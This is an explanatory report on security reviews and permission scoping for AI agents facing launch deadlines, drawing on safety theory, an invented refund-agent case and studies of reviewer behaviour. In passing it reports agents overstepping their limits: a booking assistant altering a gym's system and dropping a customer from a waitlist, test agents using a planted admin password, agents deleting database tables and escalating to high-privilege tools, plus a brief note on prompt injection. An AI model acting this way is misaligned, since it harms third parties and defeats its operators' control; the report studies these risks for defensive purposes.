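# Security reviews of AI agents under delivery deadlines, and written grounds for refusing a go-live

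## What is decided when an AI agent goes live

An AI agent uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as reading records, sending messages or changing data, without a person doing each step. Its go-live is when an organisation first lets it act on real systems, data or customers. Before then, someone should carry out a security review of what the agent can reach, what it can do and how people can stop it. That person or someone else then decides whether the agent may start. If the review finds a problem after the company has announced a launch date, the duty to deliver on time conflicts with the duty to hold the agent back until an engineer has fixed the problem.

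AI laboratories face this decision when they release an agent, and ordinary organisations face it when they deploy one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers tie an agent's permissions to its current task, and that the deploying organisation adapt those limits to its own setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation.

In one minor incident, an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the gym's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about the incident in August 2026.

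### Why an agent differs from a software release

Programmers write the steps of an ordinary program in advance, so before a release a tester can give it an input and compare the output with the expected one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* why this doesn't work for agents. An agent observes, reasons, acts and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps, and two runs of the same request can take different routes. Tests of an agent are therefore samples. An approver can learn from them what the agent did on those runs, but not what it will do next month with a garbled record or an angry customer.

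People can fix an agent's permission scope in advance. This is the full list of systems, data and actions open to the agent. An agent with no means of deleting a record cannot delete one, however badly it reasons. Six cyber security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. The scope sets the maximum harm the agent can do, not the likely amount. Ordinary programs also hold permissions that a bug can misuse, but a programmer chose which permission the program uses at each step, whereas in an agent this depends on the model's output.

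Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether eleven models would avoid using privileges they did not need. Each of the 544 simulated tasks came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. The researchers made low-privilege tools fail occasionally with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of the tasks. The most careful, among them Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, did so in fewer than 10%. Failures made models more likely to use high-privilege tools: GPT-5.2 began with one in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one low-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two. Newer models have since replaced these and may be more careful. But lost connections are ordinary on real systems, and they weaken the restraint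 an approver may be relying on.

Restricting an agent's access prevents only the harm that the removed permissions would have allowed. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small AI models on databases full of hazards, first with the access that a fresh installation gives and then with the restricted access that each database's makers recommend. The restrictions reduced permanent losses on six of eight database systems, but clearly on only two. They mostly blocked the deletion of whole tables while still permitting the deletion of single rows, and the agents did damage with the access they still had. One table also contained an administrator's password, planted for the test, and in 24 of 4,032 trials under restricted access, an agent read the password and used it. These rates may not carry over to the far larger models that most companies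 would deploy, but any agent's real access still includes whatever credentials it can find, regardless of the permissions it was granted.

### Least privilege and narrowing

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the rule to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and explains that companies never fully followed it because nobody could issue an employee new permissions for every task. Companies instead gave each job a standing set of permissions.

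Agents, too, are often given more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that works on GitHub, a site where programmers store code in projects called repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. One common kind of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach.

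Narrowing means removing permissions from an agent that already has them. Someone could reasonably object that this requires predicting what the agent will need, and that a wrong guess stops its work. In the same example, a token that can only read one repository is enough for the summary, but the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work on another repository. People grant broad permissions partly out of carelessness and partly to avoid these interruptions.

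### From prototype to operation

In a typical launch, an organisation builds a prototype, demonstrates it, announces a date, carries out the security review, approves the agent and puts it into operation. The order varies between organisations, and some skip steps.

An engineer builds the prototype to find out whether the agent can do the job, and at this stage a broad credential saves time. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) gives the example of a scheduling tool that receives full administrator rights over a company's email, files and calendars when it needs only the calendar. According to the paper, this happens because developers ask for access they may need later, credentials are troublesome to manage, and people underestimate the damage a hijacked agent could do. Managers then watch a demonstration in which the agent succeeds with the broad credential. A senior person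 sets a launch date, perhaps before anyone has listed what the credential gives access to.

The reviewer, who assesses the agent and reports what they found, joins only at this point. The approver then allows or stops the go-live at an approval gate. The reviewer is also the approver in some organisations but can only advise in others.

An AI agent's permissions may be set outside the formal approval that is supposed to settle them. Akto's *Who signs off on an AI agent going to production?* (2026) describes a committee that approves an agent to help with support tickets. Days or weeks later, an engineer edits a configuration file to let the agent change customer records, because the ticket work turned out to require it. Each decision is defensible, but neither the committee nor the engineer knows of the other's. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* describes permissions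 being set earlier, when a team grants broad credentials during development and never reduces them. Akto and Okta both sell products for this problem, and neither reports how often it occurs. The six national agencies, which have no products to sell, also write that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, but they give no figures either.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found that several had deliberately limited what their agents could do. One agent could read a live system and write bug reports about it, but could not change it. Another had the same access rights as the person using it. The researchers sought out successful deployments, so these teams are probably more careful than most.

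A team can also prepare conscientiously without considering which permissions the agent holds. Huo and colleagues propose a checklist of five items to settle before deployment, all reasonable but none about permissions: a log of the agent's steps, its likely failures, acceptance criteria, a full test in a copy of the real environment, and human oversight with a way to roll back.

An agent's scope can change after go-live without a new release. A new tool, a wider credential or a relaxed approval rule extends what the agent can do while its model and code stay the same. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) calls this "agentic authority drift". In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) report an anonymised case from their work at a security firm. Three developers on one team had switched off the prompts to approve each command because the prompts interrupted their work. Their agents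 had access to live databases, and two of the agents deleted tables there. The tables were temporary and the company lost no live data, but no control in place would have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one.

Permissions also tend to outlast the need for them. *CreepScope* (2026) defines "privilege creep" as access that remains usable after the last step that justified it. In its replay of twelve scripted workflows, access granted on demand lingered after use just as much as access granted at the start, and only automatic expiry removed it. This result is built into the replay's design, but it is easy to overlook that access granted only when needed still has to be removed afterward.

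### The people around the launch

Five roles matter in most launches, though one person may fill several. The product owner is responsible for what the agent is meant to achieve, and gains when it ships and people use it. The engineer builds it, and gains when it works and keeps working. The executive sponsor secured the funding, has probably promised a date to someone more senior, and gains when that date is met. The reviewer looks for faults, and has little to show for doing this well because the harm doesn't happen. The approver gets the blame if a bad agent goes live, and much of the irritation if a good one is delayed.

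These are inferences from people's jobs, not findings about their pay or appraisals. The nearest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, whose survey of deployed agents found that 80% of respondents gave higher productivity as a reason for building one, while 12% gave reduced risk. The teams they interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. These results are consistent with most people involved in the decision wanting the launch, but they come from people who build agents and don't show how reviewers and approvers see their own positions.

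### An invented example: the refund agent

The following case is invented. A retailer builds an agent to answer customers who want their money back. To get the prototype running, the engineer gives it an administrator key to the order system, which opens twelve functions. The agent needs three: to look up an order, to check whether the goods have come back, and to issue a refund. The other nine let it

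- change a customer's delivery address,
- change the account that receives a refund,
- cancel orders,
- delete order records,
- edit prices,
- create discount codes,
- export the customer list,
- create staff accounts,
- raise the refund limit.

After a successful demonstration, the sponsor sets the launch for Friday. The review begins on Wednesday. The agent's key is too broad, though nobody has seen the agent misuse anything. If the reviewer reports the problem on Thursday morning, and the engineer needs three working days to make a narrower key and repeat the tests, the agent will be ready on Monday evening.

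A reviewer who checks the agent's functions one at a time may still miss the most serious risk. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns that permissions that look harmless singly can be dangerous together. Here, an agent that can both change the receiving account and issue a refund can send the retailer's money to anyone. Restricting the agent's key to the three functions it is meant to have would not make it safe either, because it could still use them to refund the wrong customer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore extends least privilege from the choice of tools to the details of each call, such as the recipient and the amount. For the retailer, that could mean allowing refunds only to the original card and only up to the price of the order.

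### Three claims to test

If deadlines weaken reviews, the retailer's reviewer would examine more, or the approver would let less through, if the launch were a month away. The most direct evidence would come from experiments where comparable reviewers assess the same system with different amounts of time, because these separate the effect of the deadline from everything else about a project. Records of real launches could then show whether reviewers with less time missed more faults, or whether approvers let known faults through more often.

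An agent's permissions are hard to narrow once it works, because the people around it defend permissions that they would have refused at the outset. Comparing decisions about the same permission before and after a successful demonstration, with the risk held constant, would test this. Access records would also help if they show how long unused permissions remain in place and whether people keep them for fear of breaking something.

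A refusal criterion is a condition under which the organisation will refuse a go-live, written down before anyone submits the agent. The retailer, for example, might rule out any agent that holds an administrator key. The claim is that such criteria protect approvers, because an approver who can point to a written rule can refuse on Thursday without colleagues taking it for obstruction. The best test would compare how colleagues judge the same refusal with and without the rule, and how often someone senior overturns it. Accounts of real launches in which an approver invoked a written rule would show whether the launch stopped or went ahead anyway.

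## Theories of why delivery dates outweigh reviews and working agents keep their permissions

Production pressure is the push to deliver on time and within budget when it competes with safety or security work. Two safety researchers, a sociologist and a pair of economists have proposed reasons why it so often wins. They wrote about ferries, air traffic, space shuttles and building contractors, so the predictions below about AI agents are this report's applications of their theories. The theories can't establish that deadlines weaken reviews, but they can help identify a mechanism to look for and a reason to expect one remedy to work better than another.

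### Drift towards the safety boundary

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, thought this explained little, because people at work hardly ever follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can even go on strike by obeying every rule. The person who writes an instruction has one task in mind, but the person following it has to do several at once in limited time.

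Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety in Denmark, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes out of business beyond the economic boundary, the staff have more work than they will accept beyond the workload boundary, and the work is no longer safe beyond the safety boundary. Within them, people can choose how they do the job, and they keep trying small variations. Managers push them towards lower cost and the staff themselves move towards less effort, which both bring the work closer to the safety boundary.

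People may not notice how close they are to an accident. Hazardous systems usually have several defences, so breaching one has no visible effect, and whether a shortcut is safe depends on which other defences people elsewhere have already weakened. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments and firms had decided the ship's design, loading, passenger numbers and timetable. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see the combined effect of their decisions. He argued that if the last mistake had not happened, a different one would very likely have caused an accident later.

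Something similar could happen to the retailer's refund agent. The engineer keeps the administrator key because a reviewer will look at it. The reviewer allows the key because staff must approve every refund above $50. A few months later, the customer-service manager raises that limit to $500 because staff were approving every request anyway. The engineer and the reviewer each rely on a check that someone else then weakens. If Rasmussen is right, an organisation's agents will gain permissions and lose checks over successive launches without anyone deciding to take more risk, and a deadline only speeds this up.

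Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns help, but only while they last. He preferred to make the boundary explicit and visible so people can learn to work near it. This may be easier for an AI agent than for a ferry, since an engineer can list an agent's permissions and a manager can write down which ones no agent may hold. But his theory rests largely on inquiries into disasters, which leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. He also insisted that researchers study each type of hazard separately, which is a reason not to assume that software teams behave like shipping companies.

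### Efficiency against thoroughness

A reviewer can also cut corners on the first agent an organisation launches, when there is no history of drift. Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, starts from the fact that people have to divide their time between preparing an activity and doing it. They can't maximise both, and an activity with too little of either will fail. When output has priority, people prepare less and rely on familiar judgements, such as that it looks fine, that it is normally OK, or that someone else has checked it or will check it.

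These savings can be worth having. In one of Hollnagel's examples, an air traffic controller saves about 1.7 seconds by shortening the standard wording of a clearance. An arriving aircraft needs about 14 transmissions, so with 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second on each transmission frees more than 11 minutes of every hour.

The retailer's reviewer faces a similar calculation. Some of the key's twelve functions are dangerous only in combination, so a thorough reviewer would check each function alone and then every pair, for a total of 12 + 66 = 78 checks. At 20 minutes each, they take 26 hours, but the reviewer has only about 16 between Wednesday morning and Friday. The reviewer will probably skip the pairs, which usually turn out to be harmless. If the engineer had first cut the key to three functions, the review would need six checks and take two hours. Broad permissions therefore increase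 the risk and make the review harder to finish.

Hollnagel argues that the trade-off is normal and necessary and nearly always succeeds, but that people investigate only the failures and then blame someone for not having been thorough. He retells the case of a saw operator who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers more than 1,500 times over three months before he lost his thumb. The weakness of the principle is that it fits any outcome, since a careful review and a hurried one are both trade-offs. To test it, a researcher has to predict which way the trade-off will go: reviewers with less time will make fewer checks, and will first drop the ones that rarely find anything.

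### Effort goes to the task that the employer measures

People may know that a review matters, have time for it, and still work on something else because of how their employer rewards them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. (Economists call this worker "the agent", but the model has nothing to do with AI.)

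A worker divides effort between finishing on time (t₁), which the employer can measure, and quality (t₂), which the employer can't. The worker's pay is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. How much the worker minds working depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so time spent on one task is taken from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't mind working up to a certain point, so they do some work even for a fixed wage.

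If α, the bonus for timeliness, is above zero, the worker puts all effort into timeliness because effort on quality earns nothing. When a job has no value without quality, the employer then gets nothing of value, even if the work is finished on time. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the effort as the employer asks. The best contract for such a job therefore pays no bonus for timeliness, even though timeliness is valuable and easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do, since a commercial buyer can specify and check quality.

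The result is less extreme if the two tasks don't compete so directly. The best bonus rate is then

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The important term is C₁₂, which is positive if work on one task makes the other harder. A positive C₁₂ lowers the best bonus. A negative one raises it, because the bonus then encourages both tasks. An engineer who lists an agent's permissions and finds that the list also helps with debugging is in this second situation, and a reward for shipping would do security no harm.

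In most launches, the delivery date and the security review probably compete. Everyone can see whether the agent went live on time, but few people can tell how well it was reviewed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that rewarding the date will weaken the review even where there was time to do it properly. The employer could drop the reward or find a way to measure the review. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, which supports having a reviewer outside the delivery team who earns nothing extra for the launch. This is only a partial solution, because the engineer who has to spend time on the reviewer's findings still has a bonus for meeting the date.

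The model assumes that a job without quality is worthless, which may not hold for every agent. An agent that drafts replies for a person to edit may be useful with hardly any security review, and some reward for speed would then make sense. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is consistent with the model, but it is about salespeople and fast-food restaurants and doesn't show how people behave in security reviews.

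### The normalisation of deviance

A reviewer may also stop seeing a broad key as a fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her research on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how NASA accepted one anomaly in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, then more, until flying with damaged seals was routine. She found the same pattern in how NASA handled foam debris before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

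The process begins when equipment behaves in a way its designers didn't expect. Engineers study the problem, repair what they can and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, this is how NASA's repeated repairs to the seals came to look like a solution. When damage appears again, people compare it with what they accepted last time instead of the original design. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, likens this to status quo bias, because people interpret a warning as consistent with what they already believe.

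For AI agents, the process might start with a risk acceptance, a signed statement that a named person knows of a risk and is proceeding without removing it. The reviewer reports that the first agent has an administrator key, the approver signs, and no incident follows. The team behind the second agent cites the first approval as precedent. By the fifth agent, the reviewer no longer mentions the key. If this happens, an organisation's records would show the same finding with a shorter justification each time, until the finding disappeared even though the keys were as broad as before.

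### Does the comparison with NASA hold for AI agents?

Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, applied Vaughan's idea to software companies, using anecdotes from his own career. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to AI in a late 2025 essay. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends the essay and quotes its main argument that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable although they have good reason to know it isn't. They let agents act on that output and usually nothing goes wrong, so they gradually become less careful or drop human oversight. The danger is greatest with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

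In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, the programmer Willison (2026) admits that he too runs coding agents with almost unlimited access to his computer, and that each time nothing breaks, he feels it must be fine. In January he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year, but conceded that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and it never comes. Willison (2026) revisited his January predictions on a podcast at the end of July, after news that OpenAI's agents had accidentally attacked another company's systems. That happened during a test and was not the attack through hidden instructions he had described, so it doesn't settle whether he was right.

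The comparison with NASA fits an approver who signs the same risk acceptance for every new agent better than it fits a developer who ignores a rule. Willison summarises deviance as "ignoring safety protocols" or otherwise relaxing standards, which describes the developers in Salomon and colleagues' case, who switched off their agents' approval prompts. But Vaughan, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, attributed the Challenger launch to an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". NASA's engineers examined the damage and its officials formally accepted it.

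NASA also had damaged seals to examine, whereas the companies Rehberger describes have seen no successful attack. They have no warning to explain away, but they read too much into the lack of successful attacks. When serious losses are rare, a few years without one is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that a key with broad access adds a 3% yearly chance of a serious loss and that it adds none. After one year without a loss, the probability that the key is dangerous should fall from 50% to 49.2%, and after three years to 47.7%.

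Normalisation of deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. NASA's design allowed no damage to the seals. A company that never had a rule about agents' permissions hasn't normalised deviance when it grants an agent a key with broad access. The remedy is to write a rule, since there is no old one to return to.

Visible failures can also reverse the drift. A writer for INFORMS (2026), a professional association for operations research, recalls that after a failure involving the coding company Replit, people in the industry used the company's name as shorthand for a list of demands, including least privilege and explicit approval for destructive operations. This is an impression from conversations, and it doesn't show that permissions changed. Crosley, in a personal blog, is more pessimistic, arguing that companies deploy agents on a product timetable and restrict them only after incidents,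 so the restrictions never catch up.

Vaughan writes that how closely two cases match is an empirical question. She could answer it for Challenger and Columbia because she had detailed evidence on both. Rehberger's comparison is plausible, but testing it would require similar records of how organisations approved one agent after another.

### Where the theories disagree

Suppose the retailer gives its reviewer two extra weeks. Hollnagel's principle implies a better review, because the reviewer has time to check the pairs. The multitask model implies little improvement as long as the engineer earns a bonus for meeting the date and resents every hour spent on the reviewer's questions. Vaughan's account suggests that if broad keys already seem normal, the reviewer will spend the two weeks on other things. Rasmussen would expect the review to improve at first, until managers noticed the slack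 and planned around it.

Removing the bonus would help most if Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, and hardly at all if everyone sincerely believes the key is safe. All of the theories could apply to a single launch, but they differ in how long the harm takes to appear. Lack of time and a badly chosen bonus can spoil a first review, so an experiment lasting an afternoon could detect their effects. Drift and normalisation develop over a series of launches, and only records kept over months or years could reveal them.

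### Why people resist narrowing

Once an agent works, people become reluctant to remove its permissions, even when there is no deadline. Often they don't know which permissions it needs. A log records only what the agent has done so far, and a permission it has not used since March may be essential at the end of the financial year.

The log may also show that the business now depends on a permission the agent didn't need at launch. Suppose the refund agent has redirected 40 refunds to new accounts because the customers' old cards had expired. Taking away its ability to change the receiving account would remove the most dangerous permission its key grants. But it would also leave such customers without their money, and customer service no longer trains anyone to handle these cases by hand.

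The prospect of blame also makes engineers reluctant to remove permissions. If an engineer removes one on Tuesday and refunds stop on Wednesday, everyone can see the connection. If an attacker uses a permission that the engineer left in place two years earlier, the engineer may have changed jobs, and several other people will have had the same chance to remove it. A successful removal, like a good review, produces little that the engineer can show to others. In the multitask model, narrowing the agent's permissions is therefore an unmeasured task that competes with the measured one of keeping the agent running.

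Some broad permissions are also useful. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer, as most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life. A person who refuses to narrow such an agent's permissions may understand the risk and prefer the convenience. By contrast, removing a permission that seems unused risks only an outage if the agent turns out to need it.

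### The refund agent in figures

Invented figures for the refund agent can show when this reluctance is reasonable. Suppose missing Friday would cost the retailer $100,000, because a sale begins on Saturday and it would have to hire temporary staff to handle returns. With the administrator key, the agent might cause a $5 million loss, and narrowing the key's permissions lowers the yearly chance of this by 3 percentage points. Narrowing them therefore reduces the expected loss in the first year by 0.03 × $5 million = $150,000. This is more than the $100,000 cost of missing Friday, so the retailer should wait.

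If the retailer launches on Friday anyway and considers narrowing the key afterwards, the work no longer delays the launch. But it now costs $20,000 and has a 20% chance of interrupting refunds, which would cost $700,000. The expected cost is $20,000 + 0.2 × $700,000 = $160,000, which is more than the unchanged benefit of $150,000. On these figures, a manager is right to leave the working agent alone, even though the company should have narrowed the key before the launch. If the possible loss is only $2 million, the benefit is $60,000, and launching first was the right decision.

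| | Cost of narrowing | Net gain to the company, $5 million loss | Net gain to the company, $2 million loss | Net gain to a manager who bears a tenth of a $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | $100,000 | $50,000 | −$40,000 | −$85,000 |
| After launch | $160,000 | −$10,000 | −$100,000 | −$145,000 |

Narrowing the key before launch pays if the possible loss is above about $3.3 million, so the retailer was right not to wait if the possible loss is smaller than that. After launch, narrowing pays only if the possible loss is above about $5.3 million, in which case the retailer should narrow the key even now. Between the two amounts, narrowing was worthwhile before launch but no longer is.

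The last column of the table is for a manager whose own results bear the full cost of a delay or an interruption but only a tenth of the loss, because the rest falls on other departments. Narrowing is worth $15,000 to this manager, who would refuse it both before and after the launch. They would choose to wait only if the possible loss exceeded $33 million. This is because they bear a larger share of the delay's cost than of the loss. A manager who bore a tenth of both would compare $15,000 with $10,000 and make the same choice as the company.

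The case against narrowing the agent's permissions after launch depends on counting only one year of benefit. If the agent will run for two years at the same risk, narrowing them is worth $300,000, well over its cost. Better information can also change the result. If the retailer spends $30,000 on logging and this halves the chance of an interruption, the total cost falls to $120,000 and narrowing pays for itself within the first year. "It already works" is therefore a poor reason to leave a long-lived agent's permissions unchanged, though it may seem a good one to a manager who expects to move on within the year.

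### When the deadline is right

A decision to go live on deadline can be sound. If the most the refund agent could lose is $2 million, a reviewer who insists on waiting costs the retailer $40,000 on average and makes customers wait longer for their money. Rasmussen's economic boundary is as real as his safety boundary, and he thought working close to a known limit could be safer than keeping an excessive margin that erodes under pressure. Hollnagel goes further and holds that trading thoroughness for efficiency is never wrong in itself.

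Approvers can have distorted incentives too. An approver who is blamed for incidents but not for delays will demand narrower permissions in every case, even where this does more harm than it prevents. If teams learn that the approver always refuses, they have a reason to deploy agents without asking.

Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined "Responsible AI"* takes the opposite side, arguing that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic should make companies reconsider the idea that governance merely slows them down. Forrester sells advice on the subject, but its argument has some force because a company that has underestimated the possible loss will also have underestimated the value of a delay. Still, an accident at an AI laboratory reveals little about how much money a retailer's refund agent could lose.

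An approver can reasonably ask how much a delivery date matters, and to whom. The retailer can estimate how much money it would lose by missing Saturday's sale. If the only reason for the Friday deadline is that the sponsor promised it to the board, a delay may hurt the sponsor considerably but hardly affect the company.

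## Experiments on time pressure, bad news and stopping rules set in advance

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which comparable reviewers had different amounts of time to assess the same AI agent. The nearest experiments each cover one part of a launch. Developers looked for faults that researchers had planted in code, students decided whether to report a defect before delivery, and managers decided whether to withdraw a failing product. Most of these experiments took place online or in classrooms, where participants' jobs did not depend on their answers.

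### Looking for faults in a hurry

Time pressure seems to make software developers work faster but less well. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality. Researchers most often noticed the effect during quality assurance, the testing and checking of software, which includes security reviews. The pressure usually came from errors in estimating the project's cost, so a launch date may be tight only because of a bad estimate made months earlier.

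People in these studies got more done under time pressure, whereas most planning models assume that a compressed schedule increases the total hours a project needs. The effect doesn't always grow with the pressure. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) describes a case study by Nan and Harter in which moderate pressure affected development effort differently from too much or too little.

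In *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, Basten, Müller and colleagues point out that developers can improve their observed performance at the expense of quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this when an employer rewards only what it can measure.

Even a reviewer with enough time can miss a fault by not thinking about security. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 150 people, of whom 71% had at least three years' professional experience and 65% reviewed code every day. Each person reviewed a change to a program in which the researchers had planted two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information, and a weak encryption method. The first group received no special instructions. The researchers told the second group that they were interested in security issues, and explained what a vulnerability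 is. The third group received the same instructions as the second and a general security checklist. The fourth received those instructions and a short checklist written for the faults in this change.

Telling people to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect vulnerabilities. The researchers describe this as a ratio of probabilities, which would mean that at most one in eight people succeeded without the instruction. If it is a ratio of odds, the improvement is smaller but could still be, for example, from 30% to 77%. Neither checklist added a significant improvement, although the software warned people who left an item unanswered.

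A list of refusal criteria looks much like a checklist, but its purpose is to settle in advance what the approver will do about a fault once someone has found it. The experiment is therefore not evidence against such criteria, though it is a reason not to expect them to help reviewers find more faults.

In two earlier sets of experiments, people paid more attention to security when someone asked them to. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers reviewed code with a planted vulnerability. The researchers then told them about it, and those who didn't think they had already found it looked again. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), several developers missed the vulnerability the first time, although it was well known and easy to detect, and many of them found it the second time. Since everyone who looked again had been told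 about the vulnerability, some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Braz and colleagues also describe work by Naiakshina and others in which 40 computer science students wrote code that stored passwords. None of the students whose instructions left out security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of those asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

These experiments varied the instructions and not the deadline, so they can't show that a deadline weakens a review. They do suggest a precaution for a review that has to be short, which is to ask how the agent could be misused. This takes no longer than asking whether the agent is ready. A reviewer who is asked whether a retailer's refund agent is ready for Friday may check that it issues refunds correctly, but is more likely to notice that the agent's key can be used to change the account receiving the money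 if the sponsor asks what someone could do with that key.

Time pressure may also make people more likely to accept the default, meaning whatever happens if they do nothing. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports four experiments on donations in which people with less time chose the default more often. With unlimited time, the default's advantage shrank and in some cases reversed. Donating money has little in common with approving software, but if approvers behave similarly, the default at the approval gate matters more as the launch approaches. A hurried approver would then be more likely to let an agent launch if it goes live on Friday unless somebody objects than if it stays off until the approver signs.

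### Whether people report what they find

A reviewer who finds a fault may be reluctant to report it. Researchers call reluctance to report bad news about a project the mum effect. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) argued in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* that it can make runaway software projects worse.

Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, found that a close delivery date could reduce this reluctance. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) describes the experiment in detail. In it, 192 undergraduates imagined that they belonged to a team writing software for an important customer. One of the software's two main modules had a serious defect. Some students read that delivery was a month away and would be late unless the team fixed the defect soon. Others read that delivery was 12 months away and there was no particular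 urgency. The defect was either in a module the student was responsible for or in one that an outside company was writing. Park excluded 33 students who failed a check on whether the scenario had worked or didn't finish the questionnaire, leaving 159.

The researchers assumed that people first decide whether someone ought to report a problem, then whether it is their own responsibility, and finally whether they are willing to do it. Urgency affected willingness only indirectly, through the earlier judgements, and the two were weakly related. Students' answers to individual questions about one had correlations of only about 0.12 to 0.25 with their overall scores on the other, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

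Park and colleagues suggest that managers could encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to correct defects. But students with 12 months left rated the urgency at about 5 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for those with one month left. The experiment therefore compared a fairly urgent project with a very urgent one.

Reporting the defect also helped the students' team to deliver on time, because the team could start fixing it sooner. But in a security review, reporting a problem often causes the delay. The refund agent works with its administrator key, and will go live on Friday if nobody mentions the key. A close deadline could discourage people from reporting a dangerous permission even if it encourages them to report a broken module, and the experiment can't rule this out.

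The result about responsibility is easier to apply. Students were more willing to report the defect when the outside company was at fault. An engineer who chose the administrator key is like the students whose own module had the defect, whereas a reviewer from another department has less to lose by reporting the problem. This supports having an outside reviewer even if nobody gets a bonus for meeting the deadline.

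People may also stay silent because they assume everyone already knows. Maryland Smith Research (2019) describes a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, followed by experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. In all three, people were less willing to raise a problem if they thought others knew about it. This remained true after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference. By Thursday the engineer, the product owner and the reviewer may all know about the refund agent's key, and each may assume that another of them has told the approver. A company can avoid this by making one named person responsible for telling the approver.

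### Keeping a product after bad news

A report achieves nothing if its recipient ignores it, a problem some researchers call the deaf effect. The most closely related detailed experiments are about escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a course of action despite evidence that it is failing.

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, gave 142 people the case of a company that makes valves for trucks. About two-thirds were MBA students and the rest were mid-level managers studying part-time. The company could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve, and the forecasts were good. Two years after the launch, the valve had won much less of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The participants learned the amount the company could expect to earn by continuing and the substantially larger amount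 it was certain to receive by withdrawing the valve and selling the equipment. Of the 130 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 68 (52%) still kept the valve.

A common explanation is that people defend their own decisions. To test this, the researchers had some participants decide on the launch themselves, with the prospect of promotion if the valve succeeded. Others only gave an anonymous opinion and then, in the story, spent two years on a different project. The odds of continuing were about 2.3 times as high among those who had made the decision. But this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how well each person thought the valve would do.

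Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that people can persist with a decision they weren't responsible for, and that they do so mainly because they fail to revise a favourable first impression. Their evidence that responsibility doesn't matter is less convincing. After the adjustment, the odds were still about 2.2 times as high, so the estimated effect had barely changed. The experiment may have been too small to confirm it.

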